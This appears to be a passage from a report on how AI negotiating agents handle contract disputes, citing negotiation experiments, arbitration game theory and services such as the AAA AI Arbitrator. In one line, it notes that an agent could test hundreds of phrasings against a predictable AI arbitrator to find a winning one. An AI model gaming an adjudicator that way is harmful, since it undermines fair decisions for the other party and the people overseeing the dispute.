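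Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one principle, depending on how the other side behaves. These agents look for a principle that both sides accept, which significantly increased cooperation among game-playing agents, though these were not LLMs. An agent willing to adopt any principle is easy to exploit, while a stricter one more often fails to cooperate. Agents can partly protect themselves by accepting only impartial principles, which would give the same answer if the two sides swapped places. Equal losses and equal gains both pass this test, but "the mill decides" does not.

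### How often agents fail to agree

LLM agents rarely deadlock in a first negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller could make goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell them for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The two took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and earned nothing if they hadn't agreed after ten rounds.

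In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model played a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible value.

| Models | Reached a deal | Share of possible value | Loss-making deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

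Although the agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money, 138 deals lost money for at least one side, while only 24 negotiations failed. Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all the loss-making deals. Most often, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

Agreeing too readily seems to be a more common failure in first deals than not agreeing at all. Liang and Xu attribute 63% of the missing value to poor terms in otherwise profitable deals, 12% to loss-making deals and only 24% to failed talks. The strongest models had no failed talks or loss-making deals, so they lost value only through poor terms. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of simulated trades. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but even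 the best model's overall score was far below the maximum because the agents missed trade-offs that would have helped both sides.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the split of the gains depended on which developer's models were negotiating. Buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the strongest models from different developers were paired, all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal, but swapping the buyer and seller models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

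Patience mattered more. Both agents knew from their instructions how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round. Buyers got 40% of the gains when they were much less patient than the seller, and 71% when the seller was the impatient one. Theory predicts about 13% and 91%. The agents split the gains more equally than that, which may help explain why they so rarely deadlocked.

In Liang and Xu's study, pairs of LLMs negotiated for an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory. Under the assumed penalty for delay, they kept only 66% of the possible value. But a round between two LLMs takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of what firms would lose.

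### From a first deal to a dispute

Every one of these negotiations offered a profitable deal, and agents earned nothing without one, so they never had a good reason to walk away. A dispute over an existing contract can be different. If the law holds the mill to 10 dollars a sack and the mill can afford to deliver, agreeing to 14 would cost the chain 4,000 dollars over the rest of the contract and gain it nothing. An agent that nearly always reaches a deal may therefore be bad at holding the other side to an existing contract.

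Other experiments hint that agents can also be too unwilling to agree. The CT-Bench players often cited a contract with gaps as a reason to refuse a further deal, and the agents that shared a fishing pond seldom renegotiated inefficient catch limits. So agents may agree easily when they have no existing deal but resist changing one they have already made. Finding out which tendency is stronger would require an experiment in which agents dispute their own earlier deal.

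Agents can also get stuck, like the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment who haggled until the round limit. Experiments with such limits cannot show how long a loop would last without one. Agents may also forget a negotiation. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year, the models never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they had opened in mid-year. If the mill's agent did this after asking for a new price, the chain would not know whether the request still stood.

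### Keeping the flour moving

The agents can agree at signing on what happens if later talks stall. The first step is usually a standstill, in which both sides keep performing on interim terms and neither ends the deal. Backdating the new price and holding the disputed money in escrow would keep either side from gaining by delay, but this may be too much trouble for a small contract.

A simpler option is an interim price of 13.50 dollars, halfway between the two fair prices, with no later adjustment. Both sides do better at that price than if they ended the deal. If the chain expects to end up paying 14 dollars, it still gains from delay, but only 12.50 dollars a week. If the firms never replace the interim price, it is still a reasonable settlement.

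A deadline keeps the standstill from going on forever. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, 1988) found that people often settle at the last moment. Two LLM agents can exchange hundreds of offers in an afternoon, so a limit on rounds constrains them more than a date does. Their principals need the date because they may take days to answer a question. When the deadline passes, the next step should start automatically, in case one agent has dropped the talks. An agent should be careful about mentioning its principal's urgency, given how much impatient buyers lost in Liang and Xu's experiment.

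The next step is to refer the dispute to both principals. They can do things their agents cannot, such as raising a limit, disclosing their accounts or giving up a dollar a sack to keep next year's business. The agents could send them a joint note with the agreed facts, the two proposed prices and the consequences of not agreeing. An agent that can refer every hard choice to its principal has less reason to make concessions, so each agent should have to make a final offer before referring the dispute.

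### Bringing in a neutral

A mediator helps the two sides reach a deal but cannot impose one. Suppose each agent privately tells the mediator its limit, and the mediator proposes the midpoint. Each agent then has the same reason to misstate its limit as in direct talks, and if both do, the reported limits may no longer overlap.

The mediator can avoid this by choosing a price, say 14 dollars, without asking for the agents' limits, and then asking each agent privately whether it accepts. It reveals the answers only if both agents accept. Each agent does best to answer truthfully, because its answer cannot change the price. This method misses deals that would work only at another price, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies it sometimes must. It also works only once, because agents that expect a second proposal may refuse the first in the hope of a better one.

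An arbitrator decides the dispute, and the decision is usually binding. If the agents expect her to split the difference between their claims, each has reason to make an extreme claim. In final-offer arbitration, she has to choose one of the two offers without changing it, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

*An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Henry Farber, 1980) shows that the offers may still be some way apart. Suppose both agents think the price the arbitrator considers fair is equally likely to be anywhere from 13 to 14 dollars, and that she will choose the closer offer. If the chain offers 13 and the mill asks for 14, each wins half the time and the average price is 13.50. If the mill asks for 14.20 instead, it wins only when her figure is above 13.60, which is 40% of the time, and the average falls to 13.48. Asking for 13.80 also gives an average of 13.48. The mill therefore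 does best to ask for 14, and by the same reasoning the chain does best to offer 13.

If both agents knew that the arbitrator's figure was between 13.40 and 13.60, their best offers would be 13.40 and 13.60. A more predictable arbitrator therefore leaves a smaller gap between the offers. This may be an argument for using a language model that both agents can test in advance. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US nonprofit, already offers legal teams something similar. Its Resolution Simulator predicts an outcome from one side's submission, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). But language models are sensitive to wording, so an agent could also test hundreds of phrasings to find the one that wins.

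### Ending the deal in good order

If the mill's cost rises to 17 dollars a sack while flour costs 15 elsewhere, the two sides should part, and no procedure should push them into a new deal. The contract can still make the exit less harmful by requiring two weeks' notice, which gives the chain time to switch suppliers so that the mill cannot use the threat of empty shelves to demand a higher price. The mill would lose 350 dollars delivering 50 more sacks at the old price, and the contract could split that loss or set a separate price for the notice period. It should also cover unpaid invoices, money in escrow and sacks in transit.

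The terms of exit matter even if neither side exits, because each agent compares an offer with what would happen if the talks failed. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser described this effect in divorce negotiations in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979). If the old price of 10 dollars continues until both sides agree on another, the chain has little reason to agree to a change. If the deal ends instead, the two sides could agree on any price from 13 to 15 dollars.

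Now suppose the last step is binding arbitration, which would cost each side 100 dollars, or 10 cents a sack, and both agents expect an award of 14 dollars a sack. The mill will reject anything below 13.90 and the chain anything above 14.10, so they will probably settle close to 14 without an arbitrator. If arbitration cost each side 900 dollars, the range would be 13.10 to 14.90, and the expected award would do little to narrow the dispute.

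### Services for disputes between agents

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is the most developed service that uses AI to help decide commercial disputes. So far it has taken only two-party construction disputes argued entirely in documents. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must consent. The AI summarises their submissions, the parties comment on the summaries, and the AI drafts an award. A human arbitrator then approves, edits or rewrites it. The parties can pause the case for 30 days to try mediation, or agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

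Filing a claim costs 2,500 dollars. Even if the flour dispute qualified and the arbitrator split the fee equally, each side would pay 1,250 dollars. An award of 14 dollars would earn the mill only 1,000 dollars more than ending the deal, which is less than its share of the fee, so a threat to arbitrate would not be credible. The case would also take at least nine weeks if both sides used all the time the rules allow.

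AAA advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and time savings of 20% to 25% for these construction cases. But Quinn Emanuel reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Human review may also be legally necessary. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

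The AI Arbitrator serves people and firms, whose contracts may not involve AI agents. For deals between agents, AAA and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. It gives agents a standard way to find and record the terms they accept. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) adds that the protocol halts riskier choices until a person approves them. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* includes a field that names the method, place and contact for resolving disputes, so two agents could use that field to record a final-offer clause when they sign.

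The protocol lets its users choose the method. It suggests escrow for valuable deals, reputation systems for lasting relationships, and, for large numbers of small deals, checking delivery around the time of payment, because resolving a dispute afterwards would cost too much. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says the protocol does not correct a model's mistakes or settle whether an agent had authority.

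Others have proposed ways for agents to conduct the dispute itself. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft that was due to expire in April 2026, sets out a machine-readable format for filing claims. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) is also a draft, written by one developer and not adopted as a standard. It starts from the premise that a valid digital record of a transaction doesn't prove that anyone kept the contract. The mill's signed delivery record, for instance, would not show that the mill had treated the flour properly.

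A small vendor, Abbababa, describes software that automatically refunds the buyer if the seller doesn't submit proof of delivery in time. Human or AI arbiters handle complex disputes. The refund rule gives sellers a strong reason to document their deliveries, but it would not help with the toxin, because the mill can prove delivery and the dispute is about price.

None of these services appears to have settled a dispute between two AI agents over an event their contract did not cover. Until one does, such disputes will probably go to the principals or the courts. The American Arbitration Association expects the courts to be costly and unpredictable because they will apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents (*When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*).
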